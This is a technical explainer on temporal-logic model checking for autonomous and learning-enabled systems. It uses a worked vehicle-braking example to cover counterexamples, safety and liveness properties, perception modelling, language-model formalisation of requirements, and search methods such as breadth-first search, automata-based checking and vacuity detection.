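# Explaining counterexamples when autonomous and learning-enabled systems are checked against temporal-logic requirements

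## What a model checker tests and what a violating run shows

Model checking is an automatic way of testing a model of a system against a requirement. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with steps between them, writes the requirement in a logic that can refer to time, and runs a model checker, a program that examines every behaviour the model allows. If a behaviour breaks the requirement, the model checker returns it as a counterexample. Much of the early work concerned circuits and communication protocols, but engineers now also apply the method to autonomous robots, cars and aircraft, which often use neural networks for sensing. A counterexample proves that the model breaks the requirement but does not show why, and engineers often have to work out the reason by hand from a long list of values.

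In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) borrowed operators for "always" and "at some future time" from the logic of tenses and used them to state what a program must do while it runs. Correctness had previously meant that a program halts with the right output, which did not suit operating systems because they ideally never halt. Pnueli's definition of a system was broad enough to include programs that control robots. In the early 1980s, Clarke and Emerson in the United States and, independently, Queille and Sifakis in France proposed model checking, which checks temporal-logic requirements by searching a finite graph of states. Earlier researchers had built proofs by hand.

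According to *Turing Lecture*, by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, the early checker EMC did not produce counterexamples, and Michael Browne added the feature to its successor, MCB, in 1984. Clarke's part of the lecture adds that some people use model checking only for counterexamples. The textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008) helps explain why with an example from IBM, where model checking found 24% of all the defects in the design of a memory bus adapter, and simulation would probably have missed 40% of those.

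### States, steps and runs

A transition system consists of a set of states, a start state and the allowed steps between states. A state records what matters about the system at one moment, such as the current colour of a traffic light. Each state also has labels, which are simple facts that are true in it, and requirements refer to these labels. The choice of labels depends on the requirement. For a vending machine that must deliver a drink only after payment, the textbook uses the labels "paid" and "drink", because the requirement is the same for beer and soda.

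The braking example is a transition system small enough to work through by hand. A vehicle drives towards an obstacle, and its state is a pair (d, v), the distance left and the speed, both whole numbers. It starts at (6, 2). In each step a detector either sees the obstacle or misses it:

- If the detector sees the obstacle, the controller lowers v by 1, though never below 0.
- If the detector misses it, the controller finds no reason to brake and raises v by 1, up to a maximum of 2.

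Then d falls by the new value of v, but never below 0. When d reaches 0, the vehicle has hit the obstacle, and nothing changes after that. The requirement is that d is greater than 0 in every state.

From (6, 2), a sighting leads to (5, 1) and a miss leads to (4, 2). With d between 0 and 6 and v between 0 and 2, there are 21 combinations. The vehicle can reach 17 of them, and two of those, (0, 1) and (0, 2), are collisions. The requirement needs only the label "d > 0", which the other 15 reachable states carry.

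A run is one sequence of states that the transition system allows from its start state. By convention, runs are infinite, so a system that has come to rest repeats its last state. If the detector registers the obstacle every time, the run is (6, 2), (5, 1), (5, 0), (5, 0) and so on. The vehicle stops with a distance of 5 to spare. If the engineer had simulated only a working detector, the model would have looked safe.

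### Where the choices come from

Two different steps leave the state (6, 2), and the model does not specify which one the system takes. A model is nondeterministic when a state has several possible next states with no probabilities attached, and the check must cover all of them. Eight of the sixteen possible sequences of four readings in the braking example end in a collision, but this does not mean that the vehicle crashes half the time, because the model does not include how likely each reading is. The model would be the same whether the detector missed one image in a million or every other image.

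Other models include likelihoods. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied a realistic system similar to the one in the braking example, an automatic braking system that uses the neural network YOLO11 as its detector and runs in the driving simulator CARLA. Steps in their model have ranges of probability, so the check could address how likely a violation is, whereas checking a plain transition system shows only whether one is possible.

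Nondeterminism in a model of an autonomous system can come from the environment, scheduling or sensors. The environment is a source because no engineer can write down what a pedestrian will do next. When several programs share a computer, the operating system decides which one runs next, and Pnueli already treated that decision as an open choice. Sensor readings can also vary. The robot model in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) has one set of possible next states for each action and a separate set of possible observations for each move, so a robot can make the same move twice and receive different readings.

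Some of the choices exist only in the model, because the modeller left something out. *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism* (Mamouras, 2016) gives the example of a model that records only whether a number x is negative, zero or positive. Adding 1 to x has only one result, but the model doesn't record how far below zero x is, so it has to allow a negative x either to stay negative or to become zero.

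A learned component, which engineers train instead of writing by hand, brings in most of these at once. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) divide an autonomous system into a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the dynamics, which are the physical laws of the thing under control. The controller and the dynamics suit ordinary modelling. The network may have millions or even billions of parameters, and it usually has no written specification because its developers trained it on labelled examples. The images it receives also change with the light. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider the network and sensor together difficult, perhaps impossible, to model precisely. In the braking example, the two rules for v and d represent the controller and dynamics, and the choice between "seen" and "missed"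 represents the sensor and network. This choice is crude, but it covers everything the detector could do.

### Requirements about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the most common language for requirements on runs. Its formulas combine facts about single states using "and", "or", "not" and four operators that refer to later states. Pnueli's paper included the first two operators in the table below, and later work added the others.

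| Operator | Written | Reading | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G p or □p | p holds now and in every later state | G (d > 0): the vehicle never hits the obstacle |
| Eventually | F p or ◇p | p holds now or in some later state | F (v = 0): the vehicle stops at some point |
| Next | X p | p holds in the next state | X (v = 1): after one step the speed is 1 |
| Until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that | (d > 0) U (v = 0): the vehicle stops, and does not collide first |

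The operators also combine. G (p → F q) means that whenever p holds, q holds then or later. An engineer would use this formula to require that a system answer every request.

A formula is true or false of a single run, judged from its first state. A transition system satisfies the formula only if all of its runs do, so a single violating run is enough for the system to fail it. A requirement and its negation can therefore both fail in the same system. In the braking example, "always d > 0" fails because some runs end in a collision. Its negation, "eventually d = 0", also fails because the run with a perfect detector never reaches the obstacle.

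LTL cannot state that some run exists. Clarke and Emerson's logic CTL can, and Emerson and colleagues give "the system can always be restarted" as a requirement that CTL can express and LTL cannot. Refuting this requirement takes more than one run, because it means showing a reachable state and all the runs that leave it, none of which leads to a restart. A full counterexample is therefore sometimes a tree of runs, although a single run is enough to refute an LTL requirement.

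### Finite and infinite counterexamples

The kind of requirement determines how much of a run is needed to show a violation. Informally, a safety property forbids something bad and a liveness property demands something good. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines a safety property as one where every violating run has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair, so there is an identifiable point at which the bad thing happened. Lamport's *Session 9 Liveness* expresses the same idea as a test of whether a finite portion of the run is enough to tell that the property has failed. "Always d > 0" passes this test because once d is 0, the violation is complete and the engineer can ignore the rest of the run.

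A liveness property, by contrast, can't be refuted by a finite stretch of a run, because every finite stretch has some continuation that satisfies it. Watching a vehicle for an hour can't refute "the vehicle eventually stops", since it might stop in the next minute. A counterexample therefore has to be infinite. Model checkers can still print one, because a system with finitely many states can violate such a property by repeating a loop of states for ever. They write this counterexample, called a lasso, as uv^ω, where u is a finite stretch and v is the loop that repeats after it.

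*Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (Caltais, Guetlein and Leue, 2019) illustrates this with a lift that serves floors 0, 1 and 2 and goes to the lower floor first when two people call it. The requirement is that a call from floor 2 eventually brings the lift there. In the counterexample, the lift is at floor 0 when someone on floor 2 presses the button. Then four events repeat forever: a call from floor 1, the lift's arrival there, a call from floor 0, and the lift's arrival there. A finite number of rounds would not show a violation, because the lift could still go to floor 2 next. The braking example also produces a lasso if an engineer adds the requirement that a stopped vehicle eventually moves again, G (v = 0 → F (v > 0)). The run with the perfect detector violates this requirement, and its loop is the single state (5, 0).

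Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the "until" formula (d > 0) U (v = 0) requires that no collision occur before the first stop (safety) and that a stop eventually occur (liveness). A counterexample to this formula may violate either part.

### Reading a violating run

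The shortest violation in the braking example takes three misses in a row: (6, 2), (4, 2), (2, 2), (0, 2). A run with one more step is harder to interpret. The table below lists its raw values. Each row shows a state and the reading from the step that produced it.

| Step | Reading | v | d | d > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 6 | true |
| 1 | missed | 2 | 4 | true |
| 2 | seen | 1 | 3 | true |
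| 3 | missed | 2 | 1 | true |
| 4 | seen | 1 | 0 | false |

The table is a complete counterexample, since anyone can check each row against the rules and confirm that the last one breaks the requirement. But a reader looking for the cause will probably start with the row where "true" turns to "false", and that row is misleading. In step 4 the detector worked and the vehicle was braking. By then neither detector reading could have helped, because both steps from (1, 2) end at distance 0.

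A counterexample is a run (or, for some properties, a set or tree of runs) that shows a violation, while an explanation is an account of which events, states or components in it led to the violation and why. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026), which uses a language model to describe failures in hardware designs, sets a demanding standard for such an account. It should identify the right clock cycle, signals and mechanism of failure, and make no claim that the trace (the recorded run) does not support. "The vehicle hit the obstacle because it was too close at step 3" would not meet that standard, even though it is true, because it gives no mechanism.

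The braking table has only a handful of columns, but a trace in hardware verification typically contains a value for every signal in the design. *CIll* (2026), which describes a tool that uses a language model to help prove properties of hardware, notes that many of these values have no causal connection with the violation. The tool shrinks the trace before giving it to the language model, then lets the model request individual signals. Runs are also long. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) notes that even techniques for finding short counterexamples can produce ones too long for a reader to identify the reason for the misbehaviour.

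*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes an early tool by Ben-David and colleagues that puts a red dot on the engineer's existing timing diagram at each signal value that counts as a cause of the failure. The tool needs only the trace and the failed formula, so engineers can add it to any model checker or use it on a simulation. However, it has no access to the model, and the trace leaves out some of what an engineer wants to know.

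The table does not show whether the detector or the controller was at fault. The detector missed the obstacle twice. Păsăreanu and colleagues begin their analysis by assuming perfect perception, to expose any errors in the controller and the dynamics alone, and the braking example passes that test, which points to the detector. But the controller also did something questionable at step 3, when it sped up after a single miss, having just braked for an obstacle. If it kept its speed after a miss, the same four readings would take the vehicle through (4, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 1) to a halt at (2, 0). Either a better detector or a more cautious controller would have prevented this collision.

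An engineer also cannot tell from one run whether other runs share its fault. The cautious controller removes the violation in the table, but the vehicle still goes from 6 to 0 at full speed if the detector misses the obstacle three times in a row. An engineer who repaired the model using only the table would get another counterexample on the next check. Listing every violating run is impossible because there are infinitely many. With the original controller, for instance, the vehicle can stop at (5, 0), wait there for any number of steps while the detector sees the obstacle, and then hit it after three misses.

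In *Counterexample Classification*, Vick, Kang and Tripakis (2021) sort violating runs into classes that share a pattern. In their small example, an eavesdropper, Eve, must never read a secret message. This requirement can fail because someone sends a secret unencrypted, or because Eve broke the key on an earlier message and then receives an encrypted secret. Each pattern covers infinitely many runs, which differ in who sent what and in how much harmless traffic came before. When they applied the method to two variants of a real authentication protocol, Needham–Schroeder, hundreds of thousands of counterexamples fell into a handful of classes, all of them known attacks. However, the user has to supply the vocabulary for the patterns, which is easier in a field like security, where the common kinds of attack already have names.

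## Writing the requirement and modelling the learned component

A model checker takes a formula and a model, and the check may not reveal an error in either. A faulty system can pass because the formula is too weak or because the model leaves out something the detector can do.

### From a sentence to a formula

In the braking example, the requirement might be written as "brake in time when an obstacle appears". "In time" could mean before a collision or within a fixed number of steps. "Appears" could mean that an obstacle is there or that the detector has reported one. The engineer's choices between these meanings turn the sentence into one of at least three formulas. Two of them need a label "seen", so we assume that each state also records the reading that produced it.

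- **Invariant**, G (d > 0): the vehicle never hits the obstacle.
- **Bounded response**, G (seen → F≤2 (v = 0)): after every sighting, the vehicle stops within two steps. F≤2 is shorthand for "now, after one step or after two".
- **Unbounded response**, G (seen → F (v = 0)): after every sighting, the vehicle stops at some point.

The table compares them on three runs from (6, 2). In the last run, the detector keeps detecting the obstacle after the vehicle has stopped.

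| Readings | States | Invariant | Bounded response | Unbounded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed, missed, missed | (4, 2), (2, 2), (0, 2) | violated | holds | holds |
| missed, seen, missed, seen | (4, 2), (3, 1), (1, 2), (0, 1) | violated | violated | violated |
| seen, missed, seen, seen | (5, 1), (3, 2), (2, 1), (2, 0) | holds | violated | holds |

Both response formulas hold when the detector misses the obstacle three times and the vehicle hits it at full speed, because they require a stop only after a sighting and this run has no sightings. The bounded response also rejects a run that ends safely, because the vehicle took three steps to stop after the first sighting. The unbounded response accepts that run, but it would also accept one in which the vehicle took an hour to stop.

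The collision in the middle row violates the two response formulas only because the crashed vehicle keeps its speed of 1 forever in this model, so it never counts as stopped. If the modeller had set the speed to 0 on impact, which is more realistic, both formulas would hold despite the collision, because the vehicle would be stationary two steps after the detector saw the obstacle at step 2.

Both collisions violate the invariant, but stops at distance 1 and distance 5 satisfy it equally, as does a vehicle that never sets off. Cleaveland and colleagues built a margin into their braking requirement, □(d > L), by setting L to 5 metres. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), describes another option, signal temporal logic. This logic replaces true-or-false labels with comparisons between measured quantities and thresholds,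 attaches time intervals to the operators, and gives each run a score for how far it satisfies or violates the formula. If the requirement is that d is always at least 1, the score is the smallest value of d − 1 along the run. This is 4 with a perfect detector, 1 in the last run of the table and −1 in any collision.

The choice of formula also affects the form of the counterexample. The bounded response is a safety property, so a finite run is enough to refute it. Refuting the unbounded response requires a lasso, which is a finite prefix followed by a cycle that repeats forever.

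Small slips in notation can also change a requirement's meaning. In one example in the survey by Manganaris and colleagues, a robot must never enter a conference room while the room is busy, which is printed as □ C_busy ⇒ ¬C. By the usual convention, □ applies only to what directly follows it, so the formula means that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the start. The intended requirement needs brackets around the implication, as in □ (C_busy ⇒ ¬C).

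### Patterns and structured English

One way to avoid such slips is to reuse formulas that specialists have already checked. In the 1990s, Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected about 500 specifications and found that most of them fitted a few patterns. *Events in Linear-Time Properties* puts the share at over 90%, while *A Verified Approach for Checking Real-Time Specification Patterns* (2013) gives 80%. The main patterns are:

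- absence: a condition never occurs
- existence: it occurs at some point
- universality: it holds throughout
- response: one condition always follows another
- precedence: one condition always comes before another

An engineer combines a pattern with a scope, which is the part of the run where the pattern applies. The scope can be the whole run, the part before or after some event, or the part between two events. If a requirement says that speed must stay below 50 "between" entering a roadworks zone and leaving it, it places no limit on a vehicle that never leaves. The scope "after entering, until leaving" also covers that vehicle. *Real-Time Specification Patterns and Tools* (2013) adds time limits to the patterns, which an engineer would use to express the bounded response.

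The Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), from NASA's Ames Research Center, lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH and generates the formulas from them. According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), which applies FRET to robot software, a FRETISH sentence must have a component, the word "shall" and a response, and can also have a scope, a condition and a timing. The bounded response would read roughly, "Whenever seen, the vehicle shall within 2 ticks satisfy v = 0." *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports that FRET offers eight kinds of scope and ten kinds of timing, and picks a template based on the options in the sentence.

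A single word can change whether a requirement holds. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) distinguishes "upon", which triggers the response only when the condition changes from false to true, from "whenever", which triggers it at every moment when the condition is true. Suppose the vehicle must stop within two steps "upon d ≤ 4", and the readings are missed, seen, seen, missed, missed. The vehicle reaches distance 4 at step 1 and stops at (3, 0) on step 3, as required. It then sets off again and hits the obstacle. This run still satisfies the "upon" version, because d ≤ 4 became true only once, but it violates the "whenever" version.

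The same paper adds an optional probability field, such as "with probability > 0.99", for systems whose components sometimes err. FRET translates these sentences into the probabilistic logic PCTL*. FRET also lets users arrange requirements as parents and children. However, *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a study of a robot that helps people dress, notes that these links only help with organisation. Meeting every child requirement therefore doesn't guarantee that the system meets the parent.

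### Formalisation by language models

With FRET, a person still has to rewrite each requirement in FRETISH and match its terms to variables in the system. Language models can start from the original text. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. It identified 98.5% of the basic facts that the formulas needed, but combined them correctly in only 49 cases (43.8%). One requirement was that a navigation system in a certain mode "will" output one of four results. GPT-4o left out the "eventually" operator, so its formula required the output immediately. The reference formula sets no deadline, so it would accept an output that came an hour later. The researchers then had the model break each sentence into a tree of scopes, relations and basic facts, and used fixed rules to turn the tree into a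 formula, which raised accuracy to 88.4%.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested six later models on 15 requirements, with five attempts each. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Difficulty depended little on the length of the requirement. Only 17% of attempts were correct for one of the hardest requirements, which allows a manual override except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held, but did not forbid it when either did. The braking response formulas have the same weakness, since they require nothing when their trigger is absent.

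In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) compared properties written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ones that specialists had prepared for nine Lockheed Martin control systems. Of 58 properties, 46 were logically equivalent to the specialists' versions. One differed because the specialists had added an assumption that the aircraft weighs more than zero, which the documents don't state. The specialists also made mistakes. In one model, they had connected a constant 0 where the design needed "+1", so the check ignored inputs above 50.

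Some benchmarks for translating natural language into temporal logic are flawed. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) found that 76% of the test items in one data set also appeared in its training data. Other items were ambiguous. For example, an instruction to go to one place and then another doesn't specify whether the robot may pass through the second place before reaching the first. In the paper's own method, several language models draft formulas, and a program computes runs that satisfy one draft but violate another. A language model judges each run against the original text, and the drafting models revise their formulas. On a cleaned set of robot instructions, 96.4% of the final formulas were correct.

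Saha and colleagues also tried the method on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words, compared with 9 for the robot instructions. No reference formulas existed, and comparing a formula with that much legal text proved too slow. Human raters therefore looked at one of the shortest runs that violated each formula and decided whether it also broke the law. It did in 89 of the 106 cases they reviewed. This test can expose a wrong formula, but a formula that captures only one of a law's several prohibitions could still pass. Using counterexamples this way is still practical before any system exists, because an engineer can judge a run without reading temporal logic.

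No program can confirm that a formula matches what its author meant, because only the author knows that. Agreement between several drafts is limited evidence, since the drafts can share a mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 specifications from a model for a small programming task. Eight shared a mistake and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen a wrong one. They instead have the model write the specification in two languages with deliberately different structures, and accept it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of tasks and 42.9% on another. The specifications described short programs and did not involve time, so the gain may differ for temporal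 logic.

### Three models of the detector

Whether the formula G (d > 0) holds in the braking example depends on how the engineer models the detector. The table gives three versions.

| Model of the detector | Reading taken in state (d, v) | Result for G (d > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Any output | seen or missed | violated, for instance by three misses in a row |
| Assumption | seen if d ≤ 3, otherwise seen or missed | holds |
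| Error probability | missed with probability 0.1, seen with probability 0.9 | violated within four steps with probability 0.028 |

Allowing any output requires no data or knowledge of the neural network. If the requirement holds in this model, it holds whatever the detector does. The drawback is that checking can produce spurious counterexamples, which are violating runs of the model that the real system cannot produce. The run with three misses is spurious if the real detector never misses an obstacle at close range.

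Assuming that the detector never misses at distance 3 or less removes such runs. The formula to check becomes G (d ≤ 3 → X seen) → G (d > 0), with X because the next state records the reading. In this example, the threshold is 3 because a miss at that distance can lead to (1, 2), where a collision is inevitable. After a miss at distance 4 or more, the worst possible state is (2, 2), and two sightings from there stop the vehicle at (1, 0). Other plausible assumptions fail. For example, "the detector never misses twice in a row" permits the alternating run in the earlier table, which ends in a collision.

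The assumption also gives the detector's developers a specific target to test against. However, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that this approach can't quantify how safe the system is when the component falls short of its target. A detector that misses one close obstacle in a million breaks the assumption, so the proof no longer applies.

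Error probabilities can quantify that risk. If the detector misses with probability q at each step, independently of other steps, the chance of a collision within four steps is 3q² − 2q³, or 0.028 when q is 0.1. Without the time limit, a collision is certain for any miss rate above zero. Every miss brings the vehicle at least 1 closer, even from a standstill, so the sixth miss causes a collision if an earlier one has not.

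Independence matters just as much. If the detector fails throughout one drive in ten, perhaps because of fog, and works perfectly on the rest, its overall miss rate is still 0.1. The chance of a collision is then 0.1, more than three times as high as it would be if misses were independent.

The controller doesn't need this treatment here because its rules are known. When the controller is itself a trained policy, engineers can build the model by querying the policy for its action in each state.

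### From continuous motion to finite states

Distances and speeds vary continuously, so an engineer must divide their values into cells to build a finite model. For the model to preserve safety, it must include a transition from each cell to every cell that the system could reach in one step from any point in it. Cleaveland and colleagues make this condition part of their definition of a conservative model. The engineer must also label a cell safe only if every point in it is safe. Every real run then has a counterpart in the model, so an always-property that holds for every run of the model also holds for every real run.

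Suppose a vehicle moves 0.5 metres per step towards an obstacle and the cells are 1 metre wide. From the cell covering 3 to 4 metres, the vehicle may stay in the cell (3.7 becomes 3.2) or enter the next one (3.2 becomes 2.7), so the model needs both transitions. An engineer who tracked only the midpoint would find that 3.5 becomes 3.0, still in the same cell. In that model the vehicle never gets closer to the obstacle, so the check would pass a vehicle that is certain to crash.

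The correct model can instead report collisions that would not happen. It contains a run in which the vehicle enters a new cell at every step and so travels 4 metres in four steps, although the real vehicle travels only 2. If the vehicle starts between 3 and 4 metres from the obstacle, the model allows a collision, but the real vehicle is still at least 1 metre away after the four steps. Smaller cells reduce such false alarms but make the model larger. A model that records the state only at the end of each step can miss a violation in between, such as another car crossing the vehicle's path.

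### Estimating error rates from data

Watson and colleagues studied TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The researchers divided distance into five ranges and heading into three, and counted a deviation of more than 8 metres or 35 degrees as an error. For each of the 15 resulting states, they used labelled images to work out how often the network gave each possible estimate. They then combined these frequencies with the rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion to calculate the probability of every step.

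They did this separately for bright and dark images, because the network estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They call 20 steps in one lighting condition a scenario. The table shows the worst-case probability of an error over two scenarios, given a probability of at least 0.9 that the aircraft starts in the central range for both distance and heading.

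| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| all images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model, which ignores lighting, overstates the risk tenfold in good light and understates it in the dark. The errors in the dark images are also systematic. When the aircraft was central and pointing straight ahead, the network classified it as turned to one side in 621 images and correctly in only 499. A controller that acted on these estimates would keep steering the same way.

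Analysing each scenario once is enough to cover longer journeys. For each scenario, the method computes a list b of error probabilities, one for each starting state, and a table A of the probabilities of moving between non-error states. The error probabilities for two scenarios in sequence are then b₁ + A₁b₂. If the order is unknown, a looser bound for k scenarios is 1 − (1 − ε)^k, where ε is an upper limit on the error probability in each. This bound requires every scenario to end within the range of starting conditions for which ε holds. The researchers proved that this requirement is met for any mixture of bright and dark with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.77 for four.

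These results depend on the images being representative and on an expert having listed all the relevant conditions. The method also assumes that the lighting and the current cell fully determine how likely each estimate is, although a camera's view can vary considerably within a cell several metres wide. It treats the measured frequencies as exact, and Watson and colleagues advise treating the probabilities with caution.

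Cleaveland and colleagues address the last two problems for their braking system. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each, so that bins with little data get wide intervals. They then widen each interval by the amount that a fitted curve of detection rate against distance changes within the bin. Narrower bins need less of this extra widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider to begin with. The resulting model gives a range for the probability that the vehicle stays safe. They proved that this range contains the true probability with a confidence chosen in advance, provided that the model of the controller and motion is conservative and the extra widening covers the real variation within each bin.

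The method was tested in the CARLA simulator, using 181,000 detector readings from 500 drives at a constant speed and then 500 drives with the braking system switched on. The drives with braking produced 330 crashes, and the method's range was consistent with that crash rate at every bin width tried. The range from an earlier approach, which used the measured frequencies without confidence intervals, was not consistent with the crash rate at any bin width. Without the extra widening, the new method's range was consistent with it only for narrow bins.

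The assumption about variation within bins largely held in these experiments, but the researchers leave its theoretical study to future work. The confidence intervals are also calculated as if every reading were independent. Each drive produced about 360 readings, so many of the images must have been nearly identical, and the uncertainty may be larger than the intervals suggest. The detector data also came from drives at 6 metres per second, whereas the braking tests began at 20.

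## Running the check and judging its verdict

Once the engineer has a formula and a model, the model checker searches the model for a behavior that violates the formula. For a requirement that a condition always holds, such as G (d > 0), it only has to look for a reachable state where the condition is false. If it finds one, the path to that state is the counterexample. If it visits every reachable state without finding one, the requirement holds in the model.

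### Searching for a collision

Breadth-first search visits all the states one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on, skipping states it has already visited. The table shows what it finds in the braking example when the detector can give any output.

| Steps from the start | New states | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 2) | 1 |
| 1 | (5, 1), (4, 2) | 3 |
| 2 | (5, 0), (3, 2), (3, 1), (2, 2) | 7 |
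| 3 | (4, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2), (3, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | 13 |
| 4 | (4, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | 17 |

A fifth round leads only to states already in the table, so the total is 17 states. In practice the model checker would stop in the third round, because (0, 2) is a collision. The search records which state each new state came from, and tracing these records back from (0, 2) gives the run (6, 2), (4, 2), (2, 2), (0, 2). Breadth-first search returns a shortest violation, and here there is only one, because the vehicle must move 2 every time to cover a distance of 6 in three steps, which takes three misses.

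Depth-first search follows one route as far as it goes before backing up to try another. If it tries "seen" before "missed" in each state, it returns a collision that takes 11 steps. The vehicle stops at distance 5, creeps forward by 1 after a miss, stops again after a sighting, and repeats this until it touches the obstacle at speed 1. Both runs are correct counterexamples to the same requirement, but the short one would suggest to an engineer that the detector has stopped working, while the long one would suggest that the controller sets off again too readily.

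Depth-first search can also take a long time to find a violation. *Towards Efficient Verification of Parallel Applications with Mc SimGrid* (Laurent, Jéron and Quinson, 2025) gives an example in which two processes each send a message to a third. The third process accepts one message from anyone and then waits for one from the second process. If the second process's message arrives first, the third process accepts it and then waits forever for another. A depth-first search that starts with the first process sending first has to try every continuation of that choice before it tries the other order. In a large program it might never reach the other order, so the paper presents a search that can jump to a different unexplored branch.

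### Searching for a loop

To refute "a stopped vehicle eventually moves again", G (v = 0 → F (v > 0)), the model checker has to find a loop instead of a bad state. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, introduced a method that works for any LTL formula. It uses an automaton, which is a small machine that reads a run state by state and accepts some runs but not others. For this requirement, the steps are:

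1. Negate the requirement. The result is F G (v = 0), which means that at some point the vehicle stops for good.
2. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the negated formula. This one needs two states, "waiting" and "stopped for good". It can wait through any part of a run. When v is 0 it may switch to "stopped for good", where it can remain only while v stays at 0. It accepts a run if it can read the run in a way that visits "stopped for good" infinitely often.
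3. Combine the automaton with the model. Each state of this product pairs a state of the vehicle with a state of the automaton. All 17 vehicle states can go with "waiting", but only the five where the vehicle is stationary can go with "stopped for good", so there are 22 pairs.
4. Search the product for a loop that the system can reach and that passes through "stopped for good". The pair of (5, 0) and "stopped for good" has one, because a sighting leads from it back to itself.

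The counterexample is therefore the run with the perfect detector. *Automated Channel Fault Analysis with Tofu* (2026) notes in its summary of the method that if the product has no such loop, this amounts to a proof that no run violates the requirement. Caltais and colleagues use nested depth-first search for the last step. One search looks for accepting pairs, and a second starts from each pair and looks for a path back to it.

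Step 1 saves a lot of work because negating a formula only means writing "not" in front of it, while turning an automaton into one that accepts the opposite runs can make it exponentially larger. Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Verification*, give the size of the product as |K| · 2^O(|ψ|), where |K| is the size of the model and |ψ| is the length of the formula. They add that the exponential growth rarely appears in practice. Models are usually much bigger than formulas, so the size of the model causes most of the difficulty.

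For safety properties, the automaton can read finite runs, but one that recognises every finite violation may need a doubly exponential number of states, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. Esparza and colleagues describe a smaller kind that recognises each violating run, but perhaps a few steps late. The last state of a printed counterexample is therefore not always the one where the requirement first failed.

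### State explosion

The number of states multiplies as a model gains parts, which is called state explosion. Two vehicles like the one in the braking example, each with its own detector, have 17 × 17 = 289 joint states, and ten have about two trillion. When a system consists of several processes, partial order reduction can avoid some of the work of checking it. Laurent and colleagues treat two actions as independent if neither can enable or disable the other and their order doesn't affect the result. Ten independent actions can occur in more than 3.6 million orders, but the model checker needs to try only one.

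Symbolic model checking stores sets of states as formulas instead of listing them one by one. For instance, "v = 0 and 1 ≤ d ≤ 5" describes all five reachable states in which the vehicle is stationary. The model checker computes the successors of a whole set in one operation. Many tools represent the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that merge repeated parts of a formula. These diagrams can be very compact, but for some designs they grow too large to store.

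Bounded model checking looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps, k. The tool gives every variable a separate copy for each step, such as d₀, d₁ and d₂, and writes a formula that is true only if these values form a violating run. It then passes the formula to a solver, which either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. In the braking example, the solver finds no violation for k = 2 and finds the three misses for k = 3. This approach is good at finding short violations in large designs, but a pass rules out violations only in the first k steps.

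### When the check passes

An engineer who gets a pass should find out whether the check tested anything. If a mistake in the model makes the detector report "missed" every time, the requirement that the vehicle stop after every sighting, G (seen → F (v = 0)), passes because there are no sightings. This is called a vacuous pass. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect such passes in 2001, and commercial model checkers now routinely look for them. Kupferman and Vardi later gave a more general definition, under which a pass is vacuous if some part of the formula has no effect on the result.

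Most vacuity detection methods change the formula and run the check again. If the engineer replaces F (v = 0) with "false", the formula becomes G (seen → false), which can pass only if the detector never sees anything. It passes in the faulty model, which exposes the mistake. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity warnings very informative and others meaningless. For example, a requirement about sensor faults will pass vacuously in a model that leaves out sensor faults on purpose.

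Assumptions can cause the same problem. Suppose the engineer adds the close-range assumption, as in G (d ≤ 3 → X seen) → G (d > 0), but types "and" instead of the first arrow. The assumption then requires the distance to be 3 or less from the start. Every run starts at distance 6, so no run satisfies the assumption, and the whole formula passes for any controller. The engineer can catch this mistake by checking the negation of the assumption by itself. This check should fail, and its counterexample is a run in which the assumption is true.

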